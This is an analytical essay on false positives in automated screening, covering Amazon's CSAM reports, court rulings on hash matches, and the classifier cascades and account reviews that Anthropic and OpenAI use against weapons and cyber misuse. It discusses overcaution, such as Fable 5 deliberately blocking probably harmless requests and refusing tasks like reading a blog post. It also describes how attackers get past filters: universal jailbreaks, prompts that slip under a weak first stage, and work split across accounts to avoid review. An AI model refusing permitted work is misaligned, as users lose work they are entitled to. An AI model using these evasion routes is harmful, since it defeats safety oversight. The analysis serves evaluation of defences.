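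However, cases were probably rising fast. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, of which Amazon sent 1.1 million. The other categories listed in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) add up to at least 330,000. Amazon's AI division sent about 31,000 reports in 2024. If all of those counted as AI-related, reports from everyone else rose roughly ninefold, from about 36,000 in 2024 to 330,000 in 2025. Some of that rise may come from companies looking harder.

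Pfefferkorn and Techdirt both took the corrected figures to mean that there were few reports of AI-generated material. They wrote before NCMEC published its breakdown, in which more than 182,000 reports involve people possessing, making or trying to make such material. Most of these are in a vaguely described category, people using AI to "engage" with or alter an abuse file, so the number of newly generated images is still uncertain even after Amazon's retraction reduced the total.

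### Amazon Photos: people check first

Amazon also scans customers' uploads to Amazon Photos, its picture-storage service, for known abuse images. Unlike in the training-data scan, human reviewers verify each match before the company reports it. In 2025, the same year, Amazon reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts this way.

| | AI training data | Amazon Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Human check | After reporting | Before reporting |
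| Items reported | 1,098,047 | 21,437 |
| Items Amazon counts as confirmed | 4,376 | 21,437 |

Amazon Photos sent about a fiftieth as many reports as the scan of AI training data, but nearly five times as much confirmed material. It could also report customer accounts, which gave police a starting point for investigations.

This comparison isn't controlled, so it can't show how much of the difference came from human review. Amazon scanned Photos with Safer, matching software from the nonprofit Thorn, but did not use Thorn's technology on its training data. The two scans also covered different material, probably with different base rates and thresholds. Amazon doesn't publish how many Photos matches its reviewers rejected. If they rejected very few, most of the difference came from the software.

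Amazon also had more reason to be careful with Photos, because a false report there could have put a paying customer under suspicion, while one about a picture from the open web did not identify anyone.

### Why over-reporting is cheap for the company

Under section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, an online company that has actual knowledge of CSAM on its service must report it to NCMEC, but the law does not require the company to scan for it.

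Section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code fines services that knowingly and wilfully fail to report, but it sets no fine for a false report. The maximum for a first offence is $850,000 for a service with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one. Until May 2024 the first-offence maximum was $150,000, according to the Code's amendment notes. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* puts the maximum for repeat offences by the larger services at $1 million. A neighbouring section limits companies' liability. Grassley also quotes NCMEC as saying that the law does not specify what information a report must contain.

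Suppose an automated report costs a company $1 to send, and the company fears an $850,000 fine if it fails to report a real item. Under Elkan's rule, it should report anything with more than about a one in 850,000 chance of being CSAM. NCMEC and the police, who have to deal with the false reports, would want a far higher threshold, but they don't choose it.

That calculation exaggerates the legal danger. A company that looks at a match and honestly decides it is harmless has not wilfully failed to report CSAM, so the fine is no reason to send a million unreviewed matches. But the fine and the damage to its reputation from a publicised miss do give a nervous company reasons to report borderline cases.

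Fining companies for false reports would make them pay for their errors, but it could also lead them to scan less, since scanning is voluntary. Requiring a person to confirm each match, or requiring each report to include the file and its source, would address the problem more directly but make scanning more expensive. Amazon has now adopted both practices without a new law, after bad publicity and a Senate inquiry.

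### Why courts care whether a person looked

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private companies. If a company has already searched something, police can usually repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they learn nothing new. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1984 to a package that FedEx employees had opened before federal agents looked inside.

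Courts disagree about whether a hash match counts as the company having viewed the file. *CA11*, a post on a legal blog, quotes the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Brillhart* (July 2026) that it does. In that court's view, a Google employee had already seen an identical image, and the hash match only made it unnecessary to look again. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits hold that police need a warrant if nobody at the company opened the suspect's own file.

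None of those rulings covers an inexact match. In *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson*, Judge Pan (2026) considered videos that Google's software had flagged in a man's online storage. The software could match part of a video or a slightly altered copy, and it sent 19 reports covering about 220 files without anyone viewing the files. A detective then opened three or four of them without a warrant. Pan knew of no court that had let police rely on an inexact match to do this. The court left open whether police could do so and upheld the conviction, because police had later relied in good faith on a magistrate judge who told them no warrant was needed.

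A warrant requirement need not end a case. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit said that a Google hash match might well be enough to obtain a warrant. That reasoning assumes the match is very likely to be correct. Only about one in 250 matches from Amazon's 2025 scan was correct, so a match from that scan would be much weaker grounds.

Having a person check each match therefore also helps police in the real cases, because officers can open a file the reviewer has already viewed. The law may still change. The Seventh Circuit ruled in May 2026 that a user had given up his Fourth Amendment rights in stored files by agreeing to the service's terms. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) asked the Supreme Court in October to review that decision.

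### When the reviewer agrees with the software

Human review would have stopped nearly all of Amazon's false reports, because a person looking at the images could see that they were not CSAM. Review works less well when a person cannot tell from the image alone whether it is CSAM, as in a case Kashmir Hill described in *The New York Times* in August 2022.

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers. Google's software flagged them with a classifier that looks for new abuse images, so no person had already reviewed the same pictures. Google's reviewers did not correct the flag. The company closed his account and reported him, and he lost his email, contacts, photos and phone number.

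Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. The reviewers saw almost the same evidence as the software, without the nurse's request or the doctor's diagnosis, so they could easily repeat its mistake. The police obtained more information with search warrants and concluded that no crime had occurred.

The father appealed to Google and later offered the police finding as evidence, but when Hill's article appeared, the company was still refusing to restore his account. Google had closed the account and filed a report based on the same flag, and the police could correct only the report. A company that wants to treat account closures as recoverable needs a way to get police findings to the people who decide appeals.

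## Anthropic's classifiers: a second stage that is another model

Google's reviewers saw the same photos as the software and repeated its mistake. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses another model for the second stage. When a check that takes very little compute flags an exchange as possibly helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the exchange goes to a model that takes more compute. The two scores together determine whether the system refuses. This happens while Claude is still writing its answer, so a human reviewer would be far too slow.

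### Why Anthropic moved to two stages

Anthropic calls these filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's training to refuse. In the 2025 version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked Claude's answer.

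Anthropic says an early prototype refused too many harmless queries and cost too much to run. The improved version still had both problems, but to a lesser degree. It needed 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, or about 3,800 per million, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Testers also found ways around the 2025 design, partly because one classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer. Anthropic first replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the request and the answer together, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks, but used 50% more computing than the pair.

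To reduce computation, Anthropic put a smaller model in front. It was about a third of the size of the second-stage classifier, checked all traffic, and escalated about 10% of it. A flag only led to a second check, so many false flags were acceptable and a weaker model was good enough. This follows the usual advice to flag too much, but the main aim was to save computation.

The cascade cost 5.4 times less to run than the single classifier. Most of the saving came from a more efficient second-stage model, which would have cut the cost threefold by itself. Screening cut it by a further factor of about 1.8. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it still had to process everything.

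### How the probe and the classifier decide together

The January 2026 system replaces the first-stage model with a linear probe. For every token (a word or part of a word), Claude computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe on an open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

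The system averages the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so one odd word doesn't set it off. If the average passes the first threshold, the exchange goes to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier. The researchers ran the system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, meaning it scored live queries without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

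The classifier doesn't decide alone. Each stage gives a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, and the final score is

0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

Suppose the probe puts the chance of harm at 88%, a logit of about 2, and the classifier puts it at 5%, a logit of about −3. The final score is then about −0.25, or a 44% chance of harm, and the system refuses if that is above the final threshold. In the shadow deployment, the system refused about 0.05% of queries. Per million queries, that is roughly 500 refusals from 55,000 escalations, or fewer than one in a hundred.

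Radiologists who saw an AI's score tended to follow it, but nobody had chosen how much it would influence them. In Anthropic's system, the researchers set the first stage's influence at just over half. Including the first stage's score helps because the two stages make different mistakes. On testers' attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe can therefore make up for some of the classifier's errors on escalated exchanges.

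The table compares the four systems. A serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks found | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt in 2026 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
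| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing, but its gain in robustness is less certain. If it were no more robust than the older design, testers would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The final system also refuses slightly more queries than the cascade did.

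The 0.073% in the top row is how often the older design refused live queries after Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it with new thresholds. The rate reported for the original system in 2025 was 0.38%. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the drop from the rebuilt version's rate is about a third.

### A floor for escalation and a cap for refusal

For the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to escalate the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's own testing. They set the second so that the second-stage classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. They applied the same 0.1% cap to the single classifier and the rebuilt older design. The first rule sets a minimum recall and accepts whatever false flags result, while the second is a Neyman–Pearson cap on false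 alarms. The rules differ because the second stage can correct the first stage's false flags but not its misses, whereas a false flag at the second stage becomes a refusal.

The two-stage formula also gives a very low first threshold here. This example uses the earlier costs (L = 1000, B = 10), a second stage that catches 90% of harmful exchanges, and a review cost close to zero. Based on the shadow deployment, the second stage wrongly refuses at most about 0.9% of the harmless exchanges it receives. Under the formula, the first stage should then escalate any exchange with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, compared with one in 600 for the good human reviewer. Nearly all of the remaining cost of escalating comes from the second stage's wrongful refusals, so a more accurate second stage would justify escalating even more.

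A cap on refusals is easy to explain and check, but it doesn't adjust to changes in the danger. If a new model made a successful attack ten times as harmful, Elkan's rule would cut the refusal threshold to about a tenth, while a cap of 0.1% on the same public conversations would leave the threshold unchanged until somebody decided to raise the cap.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The number of harmful queries in real traffic is unknown, so the same rate, 500 refusals per million queries, could come from very different filters. The figures in this table are invented to show the range.

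| Harmful queries per million | Harmful queries refused | Harmless queries refused | Recall | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 90% | 2% |
| 400 | 360 | 140 | 90% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 10% | 100% |

In every row, the filter refuses no more than about 0.05% of harmless queries, because it refuses only 500 queries overall. A low refusal rate therefore guarantees a low false-positive rate, but it doesn't limit the share of attacks that get through. If weapons queries are as rare as in the first row, which seems likely, almost every refusal is a mistake, so the refusal rate is a good estimate of the false-positive rate.

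The average refusal rate also doesn't show whose requests are refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of harmless queries concern chemistry or biology and all the wrongful refusals fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05% means that 5% of those queries are refused.

### Attackers who keep trying

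Attackers, unlike tumours in a mammogram, adapt to screening. They rewrite requests that a filter has refused, so recall on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to protection. Suppose a filter catches 99% of such a set, and an attacker can write new variations that each have an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. The attacker can then reuse what worked, so most of their later requests may get through even though the filter's recall on the test set is still 99%.

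On 10,000 artificial attack prompts, the 2025 system's classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. But when Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, someone found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most of the harmful questions in a field.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), tested several low-compute first stages in front of a large classifier that looked for bioweapons prompts. The best were a probe and a version of the main model with only its last layer retrained. They reduced computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy on a fixed test. At some thresholds, the two stages did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the first stage cleared harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged.

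However, the human attackers behind part of that test had been trying to beat other defences and knew nothing about these. If an attacker can get a harmful prompt to score below the weak first stage's threshold, the strong second stage never checks it. The study did not test how hard that would be. A low threshold makes it harder, because the prompt has to look very innocent, but not impossible.

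The 2026 paper therefore relies mainly on people trying to break the finished system. Testers competing for rewards of up to $35,000 spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. They found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. This is much better evidence than results on a fixed test set. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours is statistically compatible with a true rate of one per 580 hours of similar work, and a state weapons programme could spend far more hours than that.

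The cascade's history is a reason for caution. Testers in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for it either, but experts outside the programme found one with automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks through no matter how good the classifiers are.

### What changes when a model does the reviewing

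A model can review 55,000 escalations per million queries as they arrive, so the queue doesn't overflow in a busy week. With fixed weights and a fixed threshold, it also gives an exchange the same score whether the last real attack came a minute or a month ago, so the low-prevalence effect seen in human readers should not arise.

But a model's mistakes are easier to exploit. A request that gets past the model once will usually do so again until someone retrains it, whereas different human reviewers may judge the same request differently. A stronger model also can't supply missing facts about the user, so it may not be able to tell a toxicologist from a poisoner when both ask the same question in the same words.

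Anthropic uses human reviewers after the conversation instead. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude after each answer whether the conversation may involve misuse. Claude names the type of harm, gives a priority score for human review and explains its assessment in a sentence. The assessment takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation.

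On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false flags, so reviewers need the priority scores to decide what to read. The 78% measures agreement with another model, so it doesn't account for misuse that both miss. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

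### Fable 5: blocking harmless requests on purpose

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters much broader than those for weapons questions. They covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had tuned the filters cautiously and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't comparable with a refusal rate of 0.05% of queries. If sessions averaged 20 queries and refusals fell at random, that rate would affect about 1% of sessions.

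Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the policy behind the false flags. The company deliberately blocks a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this band a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a technique that gets only slightly past the filter may unlock only harmless requests.

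In biology, the margin covered nearly the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. It had considered delaying the model by weeks or months instead, while it improved the classifier. The filter left biologists little worse off than that delay would have, because they would not have had Fable for biology either way, and everyone else got the model sooner. This argument weakens with time, because a better classifier would eventually have been ready. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut biology blocks by about 85% in its tests.

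Security specialists noticed the false flags immediately. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM as saying that Fable rejected "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", and reports another researcher's complaint that a request to "write secure code" set off the filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of the model, gives a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. A filter that triggers in fewer than 5% of sessions on average can still make the model almost unusable for particular work.

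### Sending the request to a weaker model

Anthropic reduced B, the harm from a wrongful block, by sending most flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and telling the user about the switch. Similarly, returning a suspected spam message did less harm than deleting it. If the weaker model's answer meets most of the user's needs, B might fall from 10 to 2. With L still at 1000, Elkan's threshold would drop from one in 101 to about one in 500, so the filter could reasonably block more.

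How much the fallback helps depends on the task. Opus can probably explain a blood test well enough, but a drug researcher may want Fable for the very abilities that the filter withholds. Customers can also leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that interventions were part of why his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

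A miss hurt Anthropic even though it seems to have given attackers very little. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still had good reason to avoid another miss, regardless of how much harm that miss might do in the world, and it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging.

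### Which false flags Anthropic counts

Reports of fewer false positives depend on what a company counts as one. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". This definition excludes much legitimate work. According to Anthropic's July description of the cyber filters, Fable 5 was meant to block penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems. A tester whose request the filter blocks has done nothing wrong, so the flag is false by the definition used for the other cases here, but Anthropic would count it as correct.

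Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company had started to allow searches for software vulnerabilities. This rule change helps users, but it isn't evidence that the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The new filters still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

### Telling users about a block

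Telling users when a filter has acted helps both honest users and attackers. At launch, Fable 5 also had hidden safeguards against some work on building advanced AI models. Willison, a software developer, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that attackers can probe visible safeguards, so those have to be robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. But users who don't know that a filter has affected their answer can't report a mistake or take the task elsewhere. After objections, Anthropic made these safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." It also warned that users might see more false positives as it adapted its classifiers to new threats.

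When blocks are visible, Anthropic can make probing more expensive. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the company charges for some requests even when the filter stops them before Claude has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It does this only for biology, copying attempts and advanced AI development, where its false-positive rates are lowest, a caution similar to YouTube's in issuing strikes in 2020. A biologist whose harmless request is blocked may still have to pay for it.

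### Looser filters for vetted users

Checking who sent a request can help when rereading it doesn't. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic first offered it to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic now runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Accepted users get looser filters for their own field, but the other filters still apply.

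In Elkan's rule, vetting changes p, the chance that a request is harmful. Suppose one in 50 requests for a working exploit is malicious when it comes from the general public, but only one in 5,000 when it comes from a verified security team. With the threshold at one in 101, the filter should block the public's requests and allow the security teams' requests, even though the requests are identical. Anthropic applies a weaker form of this idea to ordinary accounts. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, it says it is factoring "account trust signals" into its efforts to block fewer legitimate requests.

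Vetting helps only people who know about it, apply and qualify. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still describes a system that sends many cyber and biology queries to weaker models and invites affected teams to apply for verification. A student or independent researcher without a suitable organisation may find it much harder to show that a request is legitimate.

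## OpenAI's biology and cyber monitors: blocking, account review and trusted access

OpenAI also puts a fast classifier in front of a more capable model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for a model released that August, says the company tuned its filters against biological weapons for high recall and warns that they will sometimes block safe uses.

Two tiers of filters check every conversation with GPT-5's reasoning models. First, a topic classifier flags anything to do with biology. A reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the monitor, then reads the flagged content and blocks answers that would help someone make a weapon or do risky work with dangerous organisms. The last row of this table follows from the recall and precision OpenAI reports.

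| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Biology conversations | Dangerous help within biology conversations |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| False flags per 100 true cases in the test | about 34 | about 46 |

As in Anthropic's system, the second tier (the monitor) can correct false flags from the first (the topic classifier), but nothing corrects the monitor's own false flags, which withhold answers. The argument that a reviewer will correct false flags therefore supports a low threshold for the topic classifier but not for the monitor. A low threshold for the monitor has to be justified by Elkan's one-stage rule and by dangerous help being far worse than a wrongful block, which may well be true of biological weapons.

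Neither precision figure measures how often the filters are wrong in live use. The topic classifier's 73.7% is the share of its flags that concern biology, and almost all biology conversations are harmless. The monitor's 64.7% comes from a test that surely had a larger share of dangerous examples than real traffic. However, harmless conversations in real traffic may also be easier to clear than the borderline ones in the test.

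### Why the two recalls can't be multiplied

To find the share of dangerous conversations that the two filters catch together, one would multiply the share that the classifier flags by the share of those flagged conversations that the monitor then catches. OpenAI's figures of 96.0% and 83.8% measure neither of these, so their product, about 80%, is not the combined catch rate.

The 96.0% covers all biology conversations. A request that names a dangerous virus is probably easier to recognise as biology than the average one, while a request in coded language is harder. The 83.8% comes from a deliberately difficult test of borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the monitor may catch a much larger share of straightforward requests.

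The filters also check each exchange at several points: the user's messages, the results of outside tools and the final answer. GPT-5 itself refuses many dangerous requests. Without any filter, its main reasoning model gave a safe response 92.1% of the time on difficult prompts from biologists who were trying to break its safeguards. The two filter tiers work in series, which lowers recall, but the model's refusals work in parallel with the filters and raise recall, because a dangerous answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the filters let it through.

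It is better to measure the recall of the whole filter directly, as OpenAI did in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, when the filters also covered cybersecurity. The last column shows what the recall would have been if the checks on prompts and answers had missed cases independently, assuming that a case counts as caught when either check flags it.

| | Prompt check | Answer check | Whole filter | If misses were independent |
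|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raises the detection rate by less than one percentage point, because the prompt check also misses about 96% of the cases that the answer check misses. As with the repeated GPT-5.4 runs in the gaze review, a second check adds little when it makes the same mistakes as the first.

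The July table gives only recall, so readers can't tell how many false flags the filters raised to reach these levels. The test sets also differ from the 2025 ones, so the higher biology figure doesn't show that the filters improved.

OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that they make different mistakes. On a test of severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, responded safely 94.3% of the time. If its failures were independent of the filter's, only about 0.3% of such prompts would get past both. But attackers look for prompts that get past the model's refusals. On a fixed set of jailbreaks that OpenAI designed to defeat its earlier models, Sol withheld unsafe help on only 10.3% of severe biology requests, so the filter is nearly the only protection against someone who has such a jailbreak.

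### Pausing an answer during a check

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of checks on users' requests.

For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers monitor the numbers inside the model as it writes, much as Anthropic's probe does. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text sent to the user while a separate check examines it. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the text resumes. OpenAI first used this method with GPT-5.6.

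The two-tier filter still runs on all conversations. Several topic classifiers check for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a flag from any one of them sends the conversation to the second tier. Adding classifiers can only raise the first tier's recall, but it also sends more false flags to the second tier. The second tier is a reasoning model that sorts each answer by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. OpenAI reports that in its own tests this model performs about as well as the one it used for GPT-5.5.

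If the first stage flags a harmless answer, pausing delays the user only briefly. Pausing also means the user hasn't yet seen the part the classifier flagged. However, a pause can't take back what the user has already read, and it is less useful when the model is acting as an agent, because an action may already have changed something outside the conversation.

OpenAI has a second system that pauses Astra to stop the model from doing something the user did not authorise, such as deleting files. This check runs while the agent works, so OpenAI warns that a harmful action can happen before the pause. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user can sometimes review what the agent did and let it continue. The user is a good reviewer because they know what they asked for and are the person most likely to be harmed by a mistake. Users can't review flags from a misuse filter in the same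 way, because they are the ones suspected of misuse.

When developers' programs use Astra through OpenAI's API, a flag from this second system ends the task, so a false flag can waste hours of work. Longer tasks are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a monitor wrongly flags one step in a thousand, independently each time, an agent that takes 500 steps has a 39% chance of being interrupted.

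### People review accounts after the event

OpenAI's human reviewers assess accounts afterwards and don't check individual answers before release. When an account's flags pass a set level of risk, OpenAI may give the account a more thorough automated review and, in some cases, a human review. For GPT-5, the human reviewers included experts on biological threats. If the filter blocks a harmless question, the user can't count on these reviews to get an answer, because the reviewers are deciding whether the account is dangerous.

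Short of a ban, OpenAI can monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access or withdraw the most advanced biology and cyber features. In extreme cases, it may also tell the police. This range lets OpenAI choose a milder response when its evidence is weaker, so that a mistake does less harm, as YouTube did when it removed videos without issuing strikes.

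The stricter setting for higher-risk accounts also makes sense under Elkan's rule, because a request from such an account is more likely to be harmful. But Astra refuses most cybersecurity requests from these accounts that could serve either attack or defence, including many that it would normally answer. A security researcher wrongly rated higher-risk could therefore keep the account and still lose most of its value for work.

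Judging accounts by their accumulated flags protects most people from an occasional error but can single out specialists. Suppose a company reviews any account that gets five flags in 100 conversations. An ordinary user whose harmless conversations trigger a flag 0.05% of the time will almost never reach five, but a virologist whose rate is 5% has a 56% chance of reaching it. The virologist's flags all come from the same harmless work, so the fifth adds much less evidence of bad intent than it seems to.

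OpenAI acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge can be used for both attack and defence, and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. On the API, a ban could affect many more people, since one account may belong to an app with thousands of users. OpenAI therefore lets developers attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that it can act against one person without affecting the others.

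### When serious harm takes repeated help

OpenAI can rely on reviewing accounts later because it thinks one dangerous answer is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe. For GPT-5, it expected someone trying to cause severe biological harm to need weeks or months of persistent questioning. For GPT-5.6, it argued that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so the effort required would rise rapidly for an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn.

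If that is right, a filter with modest recall can still stop most attackers. If a filter had only a 10% chance of catching each harmful step, independently of the others, it would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one step by an attacker who needed 50. OpenAI could ban the account before the attacker had finished, so it could recover from the first few misses.

This also weakens the case for blocking doubtful requests. If later detection stops a share d of missed projects before they do harm, the expected loss from a miss falls from L to L(1 − d). With L at 1000, B at 10 and d at 0.8, that loss falls to 200, and Elkan's threshold for blocking rises from about 1% to 4.8%. So a company with excellent account review can let more doubtful requests through, as long as it keeps a record of them. The value of d depends on how attackers behave, and it could be low for several reasons.

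One is for the attacker to find a universal jailbreak. The calculation for 50 steps assumes that each step has its own chance of being caught, but a technique that gets past the filter once may do so every time. The account would then raise too few flags to reach review. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as developing exploits. The institute had unusual access, including the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policies. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

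When the institute found a way past every layer of GPT-5's protection, OpenAI answered that the attempts needed to develop a jailbreak would raise many flags and eventually lead to a ban. Tests on a platform belonging to the security company Gray Swan give this some support, since people trying to break GPT-5 there were blocked about once every four messages. But someone who gets a finished jailbreak from a friend, or who developed it on a different account, doesn't raise the same flags.

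Newer evidence on jailbreaks is more encouraging. Four private testing firms found no jailbreaks for Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for concern. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company has added defences against them.

Speed is a bigger problem for cybersecurity than for biology. Growing and spreading a pathogen takes physical work, which probably gives reviewers some time. A cyberattack may need hundreds of turns, but an AI agent can complete them in a day. In one OpenAI test, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. In a second test, it found and exploited a flaw in a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The experts who supervised these tests gave it no technical guidance.

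An account review that takes a week would be far too late for an attack of this kind. Banning the user wouldn't retrieve the code, which they could still use or sell without more help from Astra. When a single session can produce a complete attack, d is close to zero, and the filter has to stop the attack while the model is still working. OpenAI therefore has good reason to pause answers in real time rather than rely on bans.

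An attacker can also split the work across accounts. Suppose a project would raise 12 flags and reviewers check an account after five. They would review a single account that did all the work, but six accounts sharing it equally would raise only two flags each, and none would reach review. If each request looks harmless by itself, the project may raise no flags at all.

In 2025 OpenAI judged the risk that someone would assemble dangerous biological knowledge from harmless pieces to be low, because novices in its own test had gained little. It has since become more worried, and its threat model for Astra now explicitly covers users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. One defence is to let the filters look at more context for accounts that OpenAI already considers high-risk, but this helps much less against someone using several new accounts. OpenAI also tries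 to stop banned users from returning under other accounts, and it may ask API customers for identity or payment details, which makes new accounts harder to get.

### Trusted access: checking the user once

Like Anthropic, OpenAI vets people and organisations whose legitimate work its filters would block, then loosens the filters for their later requests. Security specialists, for example, may need to write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. This trusted access corrects false flags by user rather than by item, so it prevents many similar blocks in future but doesn't restore answers already blocked.

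Vetting costs more than reviewing one request, but it is done only once. Suppose it costs 100, as much as 100 of the reviews in the earlier examples, and a wrongful block still costs 10. Ignoring any extra misuse it allows, vetting then breaks even once it has prevented ten wrongful blocks. That could make it worthwhile within a day for a professional, but not for someone with a single question.

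The programme for cybersecurity, Daybreak, has two levels, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that block cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for more advanced security research that also refuses fewer requests. The table shows how often two of OpenAI's general models completed requests in the company's tests.

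| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a test exploit: GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Creating a test exploit: GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
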